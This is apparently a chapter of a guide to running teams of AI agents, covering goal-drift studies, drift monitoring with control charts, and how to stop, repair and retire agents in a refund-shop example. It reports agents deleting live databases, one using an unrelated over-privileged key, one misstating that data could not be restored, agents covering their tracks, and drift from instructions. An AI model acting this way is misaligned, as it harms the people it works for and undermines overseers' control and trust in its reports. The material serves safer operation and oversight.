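Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). An agent manages a simulated investment fund with a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. It then receives emails and news reports encouraging it to pursue profit instead. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. An agent that puts 80 percent of its budget into low-emission companies without this pressure and 60 percent under it scores 0.2.

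The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per setting. Over 30 trading quarters under pressure, agents whose prompt only stated the goal had drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell significantly for every model when a stronger prompt told the agent that the stated goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

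In a harder test, the agent pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell the old ones. All the models were worse at undoing earlier purchases than at making the right new ones.

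Arike and colleagues think imitation explains this better than distance from the instructions. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, drift was mostly small. Drift rose with the number of the agent's own replies that they replaced with nonsense. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, but Sinha and colleagues' results with edited histories also support it.

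Newer models resist the original pressure well. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted noticeably. The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3 and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it.

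GPT-5.1 was the only model that held up consistently, and the only one that always recovered fully within ten quarters of taking over after a temporary goal had lasted 32 quarters. The other models generally put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. A reviewer that takes over a faulty conversation might similarly decide new claims correctly but leave earlier wrong refusals in place.

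The results depend on the task. Menon and colleagues also told agents to order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first, while messages urged them to put the sickest first. Most models recovered much better on this task after taking over from GPT-4o mini. A drift score measures distance from the instructions, so an agent that treated the sickest patients first would score badly, though many people would prefer its conduct.

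A model's own values can influence which way it drifts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 coding tasks in a row, ten times per setting. In one setting, they told the models to favour speed over a security check, but put arguments for the check in code comments. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction in every run at first, but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the researchers reversed the instruction and the arguments, the model hardly drifted. The models usually favoured security and privacy in such conflicts, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure.

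Long runs can also fail suddenly. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for up to 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse and rarely recover. The collapses have no clear link to how full the context window is.

Current models still show some forms of drift. Simple pressure no longer makes most of them drift in the trading test, but inherited mistakes and lost rules still affected models in use in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, broke rules in 19 percent of Chen's runs after a summary. None of these experiments covers Claude Fable 5.2 or other models from late 2026, so the better results for newer models may not apply to them. The shop can test its own reviewer by giving it the same claims at the start and end of a simulated day.

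### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a single score for drift in a team, called the Agent Stability Index. The index combines 12 measures in four groups, and a score of 1 means the team is perfectly stable.

| Group | Weight | What the three measures track |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | The meaning of outputs, the steps of reasoning, and how well confidence matches accuracy |
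| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools agents choose, in what order, and with what arguments |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree, how many messages a hand-over takes, and whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | The length of outputs, new kinds of error, and how often people step in |

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then averages the measures within each group, applies the weights and updates the score over rolling windows of 50 interactions. If the four groups score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the index is 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.175 + 0.12, or 0.765. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

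Rath reports that drift begins after a median of 73 interactions and that task success falls from 87.3 to 50.6 percent. Both findings come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from deployed agents. The median is based on a cut-off of 0.85, which is looser than the alarm threshold of 0.75. These figures are easy to mistake for field results because the paper's list of limitations refers to data from financial services and to observation periods of up to 18 months. They depend on the simulation's assumptions about drift, so they can't show that real agents drift at that rate.

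There is some evidence against the assumption in Rath's simulation that drift speeds up over time. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three open models moved from the responses of GPT-4.1, and found that the distance levelled off. But the conversations lasted only eight to ten turns, and a stronger model's responses are an imperfect standard for correct behaviour.

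To validate the index, experimenters would have to run real teams for many hundreds of interactions with fixed versions, on tasks with known answers. Fresh copies of the teams would serve as controls by doing the same tasks. The experimenters would judge drift by outcomes, such as wrong payments, and check how often the index raised an alarm before those outcomes and how often it raised one for teams that were still working well. They would then need to repeat the test with other models and tasks without adjusting the weights or the threshold.

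Even if the figures were reliable, the index would suit the refund team poorly. With a 4 percent escalation rate, there is a 44 percent chance that the first 20 claims contain no escalations (0.96²⁰), so those claims make a weak baseline. No single measure has a weight above 0.10, so if one fell to zero while the other 11 stayed perfect, the index would still be at least 0.90. Because an average can hide a change the manager needs to know about, the shop should chart its important measures separately.

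### A control chart for the refund team

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that an unchanged process would rarely cross. For the escalation rate, the shop can take its baseline from the first four weeks after a release, if staff have checked a sample of the decisions. Those weeks cover 28,000 claims, enough to estimate a rate of 4 percent to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

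With *n* claims a day and a normal rate *p*, the limits lie three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of the expected number:

*np* ± 3√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = 40 ± 3√38.4 = 40 ± 18.6

The alarm therefore goes off at 59 or more escalations in a day, or at 21 or fewer. An unchanged team would cross one of these limits about once a year. If the true rate rises to 5 percent, the team would average 50 escalations a day and only about 11 percent of days would reach 59, so the shop would wait nine days on average for an alarm.

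Weekly totals are more sensitive than daily counts to a small, lasting rise because daily ups and downs partly cancel out. The shop expects 280 escalations among a week's 7,000 claims, with limits of 280 ± 49.2. If the rate rises to 5 percent, the expected total is 350, above the upper limit of 329.2. If the rise begins at the start of a week, the weekly check has about an 87 percent chance of detecting it that week, compared with about 56 percent for the seven daily checks combined.

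These invented figures show a rise to 5 percent at the start of the second week:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range | 22–58 | 22–58 | 22–58 | 22–58 | 22–58 | 22–58 | 22–58 | 231–329 |
| Week 1 | 38 | 44 | 35 | 41 | 47 | 36 | 42 | 283 |
| Week 2 | 52 | 47 | 55 | 43 | 57 | 49 | 51 | **354** |

No single day in week 2 crosses its limit, but the total does. The shop should keep the daily chart as well, because a sudden jump to 10 percent would almost certainly show on the first day.

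A fall in the rate deserves as much attention as a rise. If the policy checker loses track of rule 8, it may decide unclear cases by itself, and the manager will have less to do. When the rate falls from 4 to 3 percent, the weekly chart detects the change in the first week about 92 percent of the time.

The shop should keep the original baseline until it approves a new version. If it compared each week only with the previous one, a rate that rose by 0.1 percentage points a week would almost never cause an alarm, even though it would go from 4 to 5 percent in ten weeks.

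The limits assume that claims are independent and equally likely to need escalation. Pan and colleagues warn that field data from AI systems often break these assumptions, because events cluster and vary more than the formula allows. One faulty batch of kettles, for example, may produce 20 unusual claims on the same day. If the daily count has varied with a standard deviation of 9 instead of 6.2, the simple limits will produce about 15 false alarms a year. The shop should then set the daily limits using the observed figure, which widens them to 13 and 67 and makes small changes harder to detect.

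Other useful measures include the share of claims the reviewer rejects, the cost per claim and the errors staff find in their daily sample. Each extra chart adds false alarms, and a dozen daily charts would give about one a month. Control charts are the wrong tool for rare disasters, because a single attempt to pay the wrong account should raise an alarm at once.

After an alarm, staff first check the escalation rate for each type of claim, which shows whether the mix has changed. They then give a fixed set of old claims to two copies of the agent, one with the running agent's current context and notes and the other started fresh from the same version. Both use a dummy payment tool.

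| Running copy, compared with its release test | Fresh copy, compared with its release test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Drift through the context or notes |
| Changed | Changed | A changed model, tool or document |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Chance, or a changed mix of live claims |

Three hundred ordinary claims would give about 12 escalations at the old rate and 15 at the new one, which is too close to tell apart. The set should therefore contain mostly borderline claims, where a change in judgement shows up more often. Staff also need to run each copy several times so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for drift.

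### Remedies while the agent keeps running

The simplest remedy is to restate the goal or the rules. Dongre and colleagues reminded their models of the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns, which made the models' responses up to 30 percent closer to GPT-4.1's, though some later drifted away again. Chen had the harness restore the exact rule after every summary, and violations fell from 30 percent to zero. The rule was only about 47 tokens long, and in a separate test agents with this protection still completed 99 percent of permitted actions. Placing the rule in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses don't summarize, worked equally well.

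Gamage suggests a reminder at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. These intervals are based on the point at which half the responses already broke the bullet-point rule, so if the shop relies on reminders, it would need them much sooner for a rule about payments. A new instruction may also fail to override a long history. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old one.

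Examples from the baseline period give the agent something better to imitate. Rath reports that they reduce drift by 70 percent, but this figure also comes from the simulation. Arike and colleagues provide a little evidence from real models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The examples take up space in every prompt, and they can mislead the agent when policies change. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, old examples will teach the policy checker to refuse valid claims.

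Pruning memory helps when bad notes cause the drift. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared ways of choosing which past runs a driving agent should store. The strictest selection did worse at first because it left the agent with fewer examples. After about 2,000 runs, it outperformed even an agent whose stored examples were all correct. But deleting notes can remove the only record of a rare problem, and it's hard to know which notes are harmful. Dabas and colleagues found that filtering memories by relevance didn't fully solve the problem.

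Correcting an agent's instructions may not be enough if its notes are left in place. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent's behaviour stayed changed after the experimenters restored its original description of itself. Memories from when the description was altered may have been the cause, though the test couldn't prove it.

A fresh context removes the whole conversation. Sinha and colleagues found that cutting out earlier turns reduced the effect of past mistakes on models that don't reason before answering. But the agent also loses whatever it knew only from the conversation, such as a customer's answer to a question or the fact that a refund is already in progress. The harness has to save such facts elsewhere and pass them on. If it does this with a summary, rules can be lost, as Chen describes.

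The refund team loses little by starting with a fresh context because the order, the payment and the progress of each claim are already in the database. The shop should start a new conversation for every claim, keep rules 1 to 3 in the system message and let agents store notes only after staff have approved them. The reviewer would then have to reread the policy for each claim, which uses some extra tokens, but it couldn't carry one claim's mistakes into the next. If the escalation rate stays high after a fresh start and the mix of claims hasn't changed, the shop should check whether a model, tool or document has changed, and the manager may need to suspend the agent in the meantime.

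## Stopping, repairing and retiring agents

Suppose an update to the shop's order database at 9 a.m. makes its payment records show the list price instead of the price the customer paid. The payer, the reviewer and the checking program all use those records, so a customer who paid £40 for a lamp listed at £50 gets £50 back, and no alarm goes off. At 2 p.m., a member of staff checking the day's sample notices the error. By then the team has issued 180 refunds, 60 of them too high. The refunds manager has to stop the team without causing new mistakes, then find the 60 wrong refunds and correct them.

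### Pausing the refund team

The manager first stops new claims from reaching the agents. The manager can do this with one switch because the coordinator is a program. The claims then wait in a queue.

Claims already in progress need more care. The harness can stop an agent at any point if it is only reading records. But if the harness stops the payer after it has sent the money and before it has recorded the payment, the database will show no refund and another run may pay again. The harness should therefore let that step finish and start no others. If the manager suspects that a thief controls the agent, it's better to halt everything at once. Staff then have to look up each unfinished payment in the bank's records before anyone retries it.

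Next, the manager withdraws the payer's credentials at the payment system, which blocks payments even if the harness has a fault. Some systems check only the expiry time, so a permit issued just before the stop still works until it expires, and a key with no expiry time works indefinitely. With ten-minute permits and 1,000 claims a day, about seven more refunds could go out after the stop.

Staff should copy the traces, the queue and each agent's context before restarting anything, because a restart may erase them. They should keep the copies where the agents have no write access. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

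A switch in the harness stops an agent more reliably than typing "stop" into the conversation, because it works whatever the model writes next. A typed command reaches the model only as more text, so it works only if the model follows it. PC Gamer (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Tom's Hardware suggests that the large inbox had filled the context window and that her instruction was lost when the harness compressed the conversation.

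### Stopping everything the team has started

If the manager suspends only the payer, the other agents go on approving refunds at the wrong price, about 12 an hour. If staff correct the database and restart the payer at 8 the next morning, about 216 wrong refunds will be waiting for it. The manager therefore has to pause the whole team, and the policy checker has to decide the queued claims again using the corrected records.

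Scheduled jobs can also undo a stop. If the shop has a nightly program that retries failed payments, it may treat the payments the manager halted as failures and send them.

In coding teams, an agent often starts helpers that can keep working after it has stopped. Each helper has its own loop and perhaps its own credentials. Some harnesses also replace agents automatically. The script behind Carlini's C compiler restarted each agent whenever it finished, so stopping the team required stopping the script.

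A more reliable design keeps one stop signal outside all the agents. Every run carries a team number, which any helper inherits. The harness checks the signal before each model call and each tool call, scheduled jobs check it before they start, and the payment system rejects requests from a stopped team. The shop can test this by connecting a dummy payment tool, stopping the team at random moments and counting the tool calls that still happen. It should count again a day later to catch any calls from the nightly job.

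### What developers promise about stopping

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not hide records of their actions from human auditors or continue autonomous work after their authorisation expires. Businesses that use the models can't override these requirements.

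Microsoft hasn't trained its current models on the Code, but expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The company has asked the public how the Code should deal with multi-agent systems, so the draft doesn't settle how to stop a team of agents.

InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes Microsoft's initial set of tests, which covers 15 behaviours. In one scenario, the model has to stop a file transfer without undoing the completed steps unless told to. This rule is sensible for the payer too, since an agent that has just made a mistake may make another while trying to fix it. But the published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft produced with its model MAI-Thinking-1. A model could pass such a test while a helper it had started elsewhere kept copying files.

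In an essay of 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compares AI models to employees who might harm their company from within. His central demand, quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*, is that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that this "emergency brake" shouldn't depend on the model recognising its own mistake. Nadella also wants tamper-resistant records that show what happened without relying on the model's account, according to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026).

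An external brake is a better foundation than training because it still works when training has failed. Training can help where the brake is slow or incomplete, for example by making a helper stop when its authorisation runs out. Nadella's essay gives principles but no test results, and accepts that more advanced systems will need better containment technology and common standards. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) argues that labs building agents still can't publicly explain how they would contain one that stopped behaving as intended.

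### Agents that deleted live data

The best-documented incidents involve coding agents with access to live systems. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded, as his posts in LatestLY (2025) show. Anyone repairing such damage should test the recovery tools instead of asking the agent about them.

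Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced changes including automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025).

The cause of an Amazon outage in December 2025 is disputed. The Financial Times reported that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* carries the Reuters summary of that report. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region, and it denies the Financial Times's claim of a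 second outage.

Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the error, an agent did. The two explanations are compatible, since the access rights would explain why the change was possible and the agent's decision would explain why it happened. Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted anything. It now requires peer review for access to live systems, which would help in either case, but has published no evidence of how well this works.

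A case from April 2026 shows how several weaknesses can combine. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database In Just "9 Seconds"* (2026) retells the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a test environment when a login failed. It searched for another key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the test environment. The volume held the live database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

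Someone had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway, the company that hosted the database, admits that Railway's set-up process made it easy to create a key with too much access. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway knew of this difference; an employee explained it in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) after another customer lost a volume on 13 April.

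Crane reported that the backups were gone too, and customers began rebuilding their bookings from payment logs, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Crane blames an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.

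No manager could have pressed a stop button in those nine seconds. In another case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Narrow permissions and delays are more useful than a stop button against such fast mistakes. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to its programming interface as well, so a customer can cancel a deletion before it takes effect.

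A delay protects only the actions it covers. Another Railway customer accidentally deleted data inside a database and asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the case was very different, because Railway's safeguards had applied to the deletion of a whole volume.

### Repairing the 60 refunds

To find the wrong refunds, staff compare all 180 refunds issued since 9 a.m. with the card company's records of the original payments. They can't use the shop's own payment records, because those caused the error. The comparison shows that 120 refunds are correct and 60 are too high. Staff should also look for other effects of the same fault. For example, some claims may have gone to the manager because the list price was over £100, although the customer had paid less.

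Staff should correct the prices and leave the record of payments alone. Restoring the whole database to its state at 9 a.m. would erase the record of refunds the bank has paid since then, so the team could pay them again.

What they can do about a mistake depends on the action:

| Action | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| A refund the shop hasn't yet sent to the bank | Reverse it by cancelling the payment |
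| An order still marked "refund in progress" | Reverse it by removing the mark, once the bank confirms that it made no payment |
| A refund that was too high and has reached the customer | Compensate by asking for the difference back, or accept the loss |
| A valid claim the team refused | Compensate by paying it now and apologising |
| An email that revealed one customer's address to another | Neither; tell the person affected and prevent a repeat |

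Suppose the shop holds every refund for 90 minutes before sending it to the bank. At 12 wrong refunds an hour, it can still cancel the last 18 and reissue them for the right amount. The other 42 have already gone out. Of these, 30 were £5 too high and 12 were £20 too high, so the shop has overpaid £390 in total.

If contacting a customer costs £4 in staff time and half of those contacted return the money, it's worth asking only for amounts above £8. Asking for the 12 larger amounts costs £48 and brings back about £120. Asking for the 30 smaller ones would cost £120 and bring back about £75, so the shop should let those customers keep the money. It still has to tell them about the mistake, since their receipts are wrong.

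A five-hour hold would have let the shop cancel all 60. Customers would wait longer for every refund, but few need the money the same day, so a hold may protect the shop with little inconvenience to them.

Before restarting the team, staff should add some discounted orders to the test set, clear the old approvals from the queue, and switch the checking program to the card company's record. The team can then restart on a few claims, with a person approving each payment, as in a canary trial.

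### Retiring an agent

Some agents shouldn't be restarted. The payer's register entry lists two conditions for retirement: a program takes over its work, or its model is retired. The shop might add a rule to retire any agent that has had no work for 60 days, costs more than it saves, or has nobody to read its alarms because its owner left and no one took over.

Suppose a program will take over payments from the payer. Once the program passes its release tests, it gets all new claims while the payer finishes those it has already started. A customer may take two weeks to answer a question, so the manager sets a date for moving any remaining claims to the program. Only one of the two can be responsible for a claim at a time, or both may pay it.

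The successor shouldn't automatically inherit the old agent's memory. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, some models continued in the wrong direction after taking over from an agent that had drifted. The payer keeps no memory between claims. But if the shop retired a reviewer with stored notes, staff would pass on only facts they had checked, such as a supplier's new address.

The shop archives the old agent's traces, prompts and test results, because a customer may dispute a refund months later. Once the provider has withdrawn the model, staff can replay a recorded run but can't run the agent live again. The archive contains names, addresses and bank details, so the shop should set a date for deleting it and restrict who can read it until then.

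Turning off the agent doesn't remove its access. The shop has to cancel the agent's credentials in every system that accepts them, including the payment system, the order database and any email account. It should also delete copies of keys from files and scripts. The agent at PocketOS found its key in a file unrelated to its task.

Other software may still call the payer after it is shut down. The register's "agents that depend on it" field gives staff a list to check, but the list may be incomplete. The shop can keep the payer's old address active for a while, returning an error to each caller and logging who called. This period has to be longer than the longest gap between scheduled jobs, since a 30-day watch could miss a report that runs every three months. Once a full period has passed without a call, staff can remove the address and then mark the payer as retired in the register.

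It's hard to say how many companies take these steps. Most respondents in Sinch's survey had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent, but that doesn't show whether they also cancelled the agents' keys. Few of the agents that Xiong and colleagues counted on blockchains had a live service, but many of the others may never have worked, so they are better evidence of neglected registers than of abandoned agents with live access. The shop can check for leftover keys by listing every key its systems accept and matching each to an active agent and a current owner. If a key has neither, the shop should check the logs for anything that still uses it before cancelling it.
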